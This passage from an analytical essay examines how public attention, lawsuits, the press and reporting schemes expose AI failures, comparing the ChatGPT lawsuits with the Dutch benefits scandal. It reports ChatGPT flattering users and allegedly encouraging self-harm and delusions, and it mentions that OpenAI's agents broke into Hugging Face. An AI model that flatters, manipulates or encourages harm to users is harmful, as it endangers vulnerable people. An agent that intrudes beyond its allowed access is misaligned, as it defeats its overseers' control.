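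By June 2026 OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits over such harms, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Some came from the families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and from the family of a man killed at Florida State University. The families say the attackers had used ChatGPT. As far as we know, the families themselves had never asked it anything about the matter. Nobody could have identified them as people it would affect when OpenAI released it, which is the difficulty Goodin described.

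On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that the company and Altman knew of serious risks, suppressed internal warnings and marketed ChatGPT to children as safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). According to the Miami Herald, the state also alleges in its 83-page complaint that OpenAI designed the chatbot to act as a friend or even a romantic partner so that people would keep using and paying for it. In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

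Eight more states sued separately under their consumer protection laws on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also say that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests its product. No court has ruled on these claims.

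OpenAI denies that it neglects safety. It told NPR that it had built protections for minors into its products, including parental controls and a tool that estimates a user's age. On the Florida State University shooting, it said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, and Fortune notes that all the states' examples may date from before then. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

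OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both figures could be true and still be weak evidence about the cases in court. If 99 teenagers use a chatbot for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, their average is 14.7 minutes. OpenAI's own study had found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users.

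The states' lawyers also have political interests, since voters elect the attorney general in all nine states and suing an unpopular technology company may help a campaign. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans, while 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The allegations may still be true, but a complaint presents only one side's case, and a state has as much reason as OpenAI to be selective with its evidence.

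### Why one alarm worked faster

The Dutch story contains two failures with different histories, so the table separates them.

| | Harsh repayment demands | Nationality in the risk model | Chatbot harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known warning | 2014, from parents | April 2017, from a tip | March 2025, from emails |
| First confirmation | August 2017, by the Ombudsman | April 2019, by the department's director | August 2025, by OpenAI |
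| First major change | October 2019, by a court | October 2018, after retraining | August 2025, with a new model |

OpenAI changed its product about five months after the emails, while the Dutch parents waited about five years for the court. This comparison leaves out earlier warnings inside OpenAI, and the change may not have fixed the problem.

One reason is that a company can replace a model for everybody in a day, whereas the Dutch authority was applying a rule that judges had repeatedly approved. Evidence was also easier to get in the ChatGPT cases. Families could read what ChatGPT had written, and Florida's prosecutors reviewed the chat logs of the man accused of the university shooting. A Dutch parent saw a letter demanding money but could not see her risk score, and the official who handled her file could not see the reasons for the score.

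The parents also met more disbelief than ChatGPT's users did. The authority had already treated them as suspected fraudsters, so officials could take their protests as what a fraudster would say. ChatGPT's users faced no such accusation, and they were also customers. When many of them objected to the chatbot's flattery in April 2025, the company withdrew the update within days. The company took longer to deal with users in distress, who were few, often isolated, and sometimes delighted with the product.

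OpenAI was working on the first improvements before the lawsuits. GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusional ideas, came out in the same month that Raine's parents sued, so OpenAI must have developed it beforehand. In June, the company's head of safety systems had told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. The suit brought an admission about long conversations and gave other families an example to follow. Lawsuits may also have influenced Character.AI, a smaller competitor, which settled several families' claims in January 2026 and has barred users under 18 from talking to its chatbots. NPR does not establish that the suits caused the ban.

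The general public did not find the failure in either case. In the Netherlands, a lawyer, an ombudsman, two news organisations and a couple of stubborn members of parliament did most of the work of exposing it. In the United States, reporters, the families' lawyers and OpenAI's own researchers did. This fits Lippmann's view that bystanders can help only after somebody else has challenged the powerful party. But his preferred remedy, a settlement between the parties, was never available to the Dutch parents, because the other party could stop their income and had no need to negotiate. Lippmann wanted the public to step in when this happens.

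The specialists also needed the public to be interested. A newspaper can put two reporters on benefit claims for years only if people will read the results, and an elected attorney general brings cases that voters care about. We don't know how often this kind of alarm fails. The Eindhoven parents had a lawyer whose own family was involved and who would not give up. If parents who used another agency had lost their benefits and not found a lawyer like her, we might never have heard of them.

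## What wider public attention adds and what it costs

People who pay attention to AI can find unreported failures, or press a company or government to fix failures that others have found. Only people who encounter a failure can find it, but even someone who has never used a chatbot can press for a fix, for example by writing to a senator.

### What more observers would find

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a children's medicine, and each parent who gets a wrong answer has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 18% if 20 parents get a wrong answer (1 − 0.99^20) and 99% if 500 do.

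More observers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each parent has a 0.1% chance of raising one, for example by typing the child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms and then blaming the chatbot. The chance of at least one false alarm is 2% with 20 parents and 39% with 500. The formula is the same as for rare harms in a trial, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, where *r* is now each parent's chance of raising a false alarm and *n* is the number of parents.

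Whoever receives the reports can filter out many mistakes by waiting until three people describe the same fault.

| Parents | At least one true report | At least one false alarm | At least three true reports | At least three false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 88% | 1.4% |

With 500 parents, waiting for three reports eliminates almost all false alarms and still catches the fault 88% of the time. The same rule almost never catches the fault with 20 parents, so someone has to follow up single reports of faults that few people encounter.

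Now suppose news of the problem reaches 10,000 people who have never asked the chatbot about medicine, and each of them, like each of the 500 parents, has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. On average, the parents send five true reports and 0.5 false ones, while the newcomers send ten false ones. The share of reports that are true falls from 91% to 32%, and the chance of detecting the fault stays the same. The newcomers can help only by putting pressure on the company, since a company that ignores five parents may listen to 10,000 voters.

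These calculations assume that parents report the fault independently of one another. Real users often miss the same faults. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the wrong dose looks too plausible for any parent to question, and a 50% chance that it looks odd, in which case each parent has a 2% chance of reporting it. Each parent's overall chance of reporting it is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report cannot exceed 50%, even with a million parents.

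Reports are also not independent when people repeat what they have heard. Three reports may then come from one observation, in which case waiting for the third gives no protection.

### How vivid stories outrun their evidence

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this habit can mislead a whole society through a process they call an availability cascade. Somebody voices a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes it easier to remember and so seem more plausible. Some people who know little about the subject join in because they assume that others know more, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous.

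One example is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, used interim results from the manufacturer's animal tests to estimate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer by the age of six. It planned for so many outlets to repeat the estimate that consumers could not avoid hearing it. The television programme *60 Minutes* ran the story, the actress Meryl Streep joined the protest, and schools stopped serving apples. Somebody who heard the warning from a newspaper, a talk show and a film star might have counted three sources, but all three relied on the same estimate.

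The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. Demand for apples had collapsed before the agency announced the first figure. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market. Kuran and Sunstein mention a 1998 newspaper article that disputed this account and defended the science behind the warning.

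Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that the local government had built beside a buried chemical dump. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read frightening stories in the local paper and began going door to door. Two studies then reported miscarriages, other illnesses and damaged chromosomes among residents. Scientists later discredited both, but by 1980 the authorities had arranged to move more than 900 families, and Congress had passed a law setting aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein write that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

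They chose these cases because the cases fit the theory, so they can't show how often cascades mislead people. They also think such campaigns often do good by forcing a long-neglected problem into the open, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. They don't use the term "cascade" when many people detect a serious risk independently.

The complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 were fairly independent of one another. Users posted answers they had received themselves, on subjects from mathematics to medication, so a thousand posts would contain many separate observations.

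A warning that spread in September 2026 rested on much less evidence. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column, reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X got 142 million views. Anthropic's chief executive and others had given similar warnings for years with less effect. The head of Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, then agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%.

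Those two people may be right, and they had seen things the public had not. But the post's 142 million views add nothing to the evidence, because hardly anyone who read or shared it could check its claims.

### Public interest fades but institutions remain

Public interest in a problem seldom lasts. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided its course into five stages. At first, few people notice the problem. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would require of them. With AI, for example, parents might demand that chatbots turn away children, then discover that every adult would have to prove their age. Interest gradually declines in the fourth stage, and in the last the problem gets only occasional attention.

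Downs based the stages on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the same pattern in the American government's actions. It counted 2,071 times the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade for these changes, and the peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

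Activity in five policy areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This figure is rough because the study's table puts the peak for one area, education, in the last decade measured, which leaves no later period to compare. Founding an agency also doesn't necessarily solve a problem. But the study gives some reason to think that a short burst of attention can have lasting effects if it produces an office or a law. Mistaken responses can last too. By 1994, long after the panic at Love Canal, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites.

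American concern about AI has not yet begun to decline. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report on Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey. The table shows the percentage of adults who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
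| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022, when the figure was 38%, and 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the latest survey, so the change since 2025 may be due to chance. Although the total has changed little since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

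These figures measure feelings about AI in general, and much of the worry may be about AI that works well. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. A translator who loses her job to an accurate program has good reason to be concerned, even though the program works well for its users. So we can't tell from the poll how many people are watching for failures, or whether they would recognise one.

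### Judging AI by a weaker product

Another objection to broad attention is that most people know AI only through products well behind the best. In an opinion column, VandeHei and Allen contrast an imaginary typical manager, who uses AI for searches and emails and does not understand the excitement, with an imaginary Anthropic employee, who works with models weeks before their release. People who work with AI describe a similar gap.

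Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the company's best. Many people would expect the AI they can speak with to be the cleverest one. Willison was responding to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, who had written that the voice mode fumbled simple questions while OpenAI's best paid programming model could spend an hour reorganising a large program on its own. Karpathy explained the gap by saying that training works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that companies concentrate on the work businesses pay most for.

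According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks many people formed their opinion of AI from the silly mistakes of free or outdated products. Willison quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans as saying that at least 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay. Evans thought OpenAI was introducing advertising partly to afford to give these users its best models, which would narrow the gap between the free and paid versions.

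The objection works well against someone who sees a chatbot fail a riddle and concludes that AI could never break into a government website. It is weaker when the concern is the failures themselves. If most people use the free product, its faults affect the most people, and an engineer who works only with the best model may never see them. A wrong answer from an old model is just as wrong for the person who relies on it. But newer models fail less often on the same requests, so a complaint is much more useful if it includes the product and the date.

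A more accurate picture might not reassure the public either. VandeHei and Allen write that many people who build AI or use it obsessively fear it could destroy humanity. If the manager spent a month with the employee's models, he might end up more worried.

### Whether to pay attention now

Those who argue for broad attention say that people should pay attention *now*. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why timing is so difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his own summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

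Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but cities, jobs and fuel supplies depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and organise their lives and businesses around it.

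An AI model can be easy to replace even when an organisation's reliance on it is hard to undo. OpenAI could replace a faulty model within about a day, but a hospital that has dismissed its medical secretaries can't rehire them in a day if the program that writes its letters turns out to be unreliable. The easiest time for the hospital to ask questions is before it signs the contract.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution. The mistakes that later appear may also be too small or too rare to justify the expense.

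A simple case shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a city is ordering a program to decide on housing benefit. An appeals procedure would cost €1 million to include now and €5 million to add later. If *p* is the chance that the city will turn out to need it, acting now is cheaper on average when

*p* > *E* / (*L* + *H*)

where *E* is the cost of acting early, *L* is the cost of acting late, and *H* is the harm that happens in the meantime. If *H* is zero, the city should act now if the chance is above 20%. If waiting would also let the program wrongly refuse €5 million in benefits, the threshold falls to 10%.

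Croy objects that for a truly new technology, nobody knows any of these numbers. But he thinks complete ignorance is unusual, and that people in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of a petrol car. Similarly, a city that orders a benefits program today can study the Dutch scandal.

There is a serious case for the public to wait before turning its attention to overlooked AI failures. Nobody knows which failures will matter most, so people who start watching early may watch the wrong ones and may lose interest before the important ones appear. A rule for this year's chatbot may not suit next year's, and the developer may have fixed the fault by then.

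Acting too soon can also do harm. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, the American government introduced costly security measures against terrorism, although investigators had found no evidence of a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the measures may have caused deaths by making flying more expensive and inconvenient, so that some people drove instead, which is more dangerous. They wrote this two years before the attacks of September 2001, after which few people would have called airport security an overreaction. So a judgment that the public has panicked can also be premature.

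In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the rule that governments should regulate whenever harm is possible, even without evidence that it is likely. He argues that the rule gives no guidance because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A health service that bans an AI program for reading scans prevents the program's mistakes but misses the tumours it would have found. The same reasoning counts against assuming that delay is safe.

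Waiting is most reasonable when a mistake would soon become obvious and somebody could undo it, as when a chatbot suddenly starts flattering everyone. It is less reasonable when a program wrongly refuses loans, because an applicant may lose a house before anyone finds the pattern. A developer that lets people download a model cannot recall the copies, so the time to question that decision is before the release.

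### What pressure has changed

The clearest case of users changing a developer's conduct is still the withdrawal of ChatGPT's flattering update. Dai and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because likes and reposts on X gave a rough count showing that many people had met the same behavior and agreed it was a problem. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. These stories reached national magazines but brought no response as quick. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was harder to fix, but also because separate personal stories are less convincing evidence of a pattern.

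Opposition to data centres has changed some building plans. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but said it would look for another in the area. Dai mentions national polls in which new data centres were about as unpopular as new nuclear or coal plants, or more so. Blocking a data centre site is a different kind of success from getting a chatbot repaired. The Caledonia residents lived nearby and were directly affected, and they objected to a building, not to anything an AI system had done.

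Coxon's post immediately affected what politicians in Congress said. Within two days, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a race to build a "death machine", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had strongly supported fast AI development, said that the technology needed guardrails. Many others called for regulation. The post was probably not the only cause, since people in Washington were already nervous after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Much also has to happen between calls for a law and its passage, and by Downs's account these calls come before people start to consider the cost.

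Campaigners disagree about whether to seek a mass movement at all. Many people dislike AI, but few will give up their time to protest against it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most, although a recent NBC News poll had found that voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they did the immigration agency ICE.

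The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement on AI because popular demands, such as a halt to new data centres, are not always good policy. He fears that a mass campaign would drop the most serious risks, and a 2025 poll by Seismic found that human extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that those who organise will shape them.

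Leicht's objection is strongest for dangers that only specialists can assess. It is weaker for everyday failures, because some of those that have done the most visible harm fall under popular causes such as child safety.

Fear can also have violent results. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk that AI would destroy humanity, and some people online cheered the attack. PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum he had used, condemned it. One attack can't show that wider concern leads to violence, and Transformer points out that decades of campaigning on climate change have produced little of it.

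### Reporting schemes, incident databases and citizens' panels

Some schemes try to collect what the public knows without waiting for wide public attention. Dai and colleagues, for example, propose pooling people's reports about a particular AI system.

Who runs the scheme greatly affects what it can learn and do. A developer knows when it changed the system and can repair it quickly, but it can also define the subject narrowly or ignore the results. A charity or a regulator can go to the press or the courts, but sees little beyond the reports. A hospital that uses an AI program to write its notes is in between, since it can warn its own doctors and, as a customer, put pressure on the supplier.

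As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Health workers first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination through case studies, but only later analysis of reports in the American vaccine reporting system showed that the added risk was mainly in younger men. By contrast, a complaint system can deal with every case and still miss the general problem. The American consumer finance regulator passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Researchers have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or new law that had followed.

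Projects on recommendation and pay algorithms have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used its RegretsReporter browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people wished they had not seen. A disproportionate share of these videos came from YouTube's own recommendations, and people who did not speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which collects drivers' records of what ride-hailing companies pay them, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

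Some groups complain more readily than others, so the people who send reports are not a random sample. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a 2025 paper by Dai and others, addresses this by setting a limit on how much reporting rates could plausibly differ. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 200 of them from a minority, and the bank receives 40 complaints from the minority and 60 from the other 800. The minority complains 2.7 times as often per person. If we assume that its members are at most 1.5 times as likely to report the same treatment, they must have suffered harm at least 1.8 times as often as the others. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit, which readers can see and dispute.

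Researchers can also look for patterns in what people already post. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) sorted posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum by subject. Posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and an observer could have spotted the growth almost as it happened. Many of the posts were favourable, and personal stories of a positive effect made up 20% of the posts about therapy, compared with 1.8% of all posts. OpenAI could have used the growth to decide where to look for problems a year before the worst cases became public, although the growth alone would not have shown that anything was wrong.

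Incident databases already exist for AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers news reports from around the world. They are useful records of what has gone wrong, but they cover every kind of AI system, and most of their entries are news stories, often about misuse. For example, one entry concerns police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software. Readers can learn about police conduct from it, but very little about how often the software is wrong. Failures that don't make the news are unlikely to appear at all, so the number of recorded incidents depends partly on what journalists find interesting.

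Citizens' panels and public consultations ask a chosen group for its views, so they do not depend on who is angry enough to complain. In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how the world should share the wealth from AI, and it later asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI's role in democracy. In 2023, it worked with Anthropic on an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a test model to follow them. The experiment shows that a developer can use such advice, but it still decides whether to take it.

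Paid participants have their own biases. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that nobody is sure how this affects who takes part.

A panel is a poor way to find failures, because most of its members will never have encountered them. It is better suited to deciding how much a known failure matters. When Anthropic made Claude Code answer faster but do slightly worse work, no test could settle whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. A panel of programmers and their customers could have given the company an opinion before it made the change. Instead, the company learned what people thought from several weeks of complaints.
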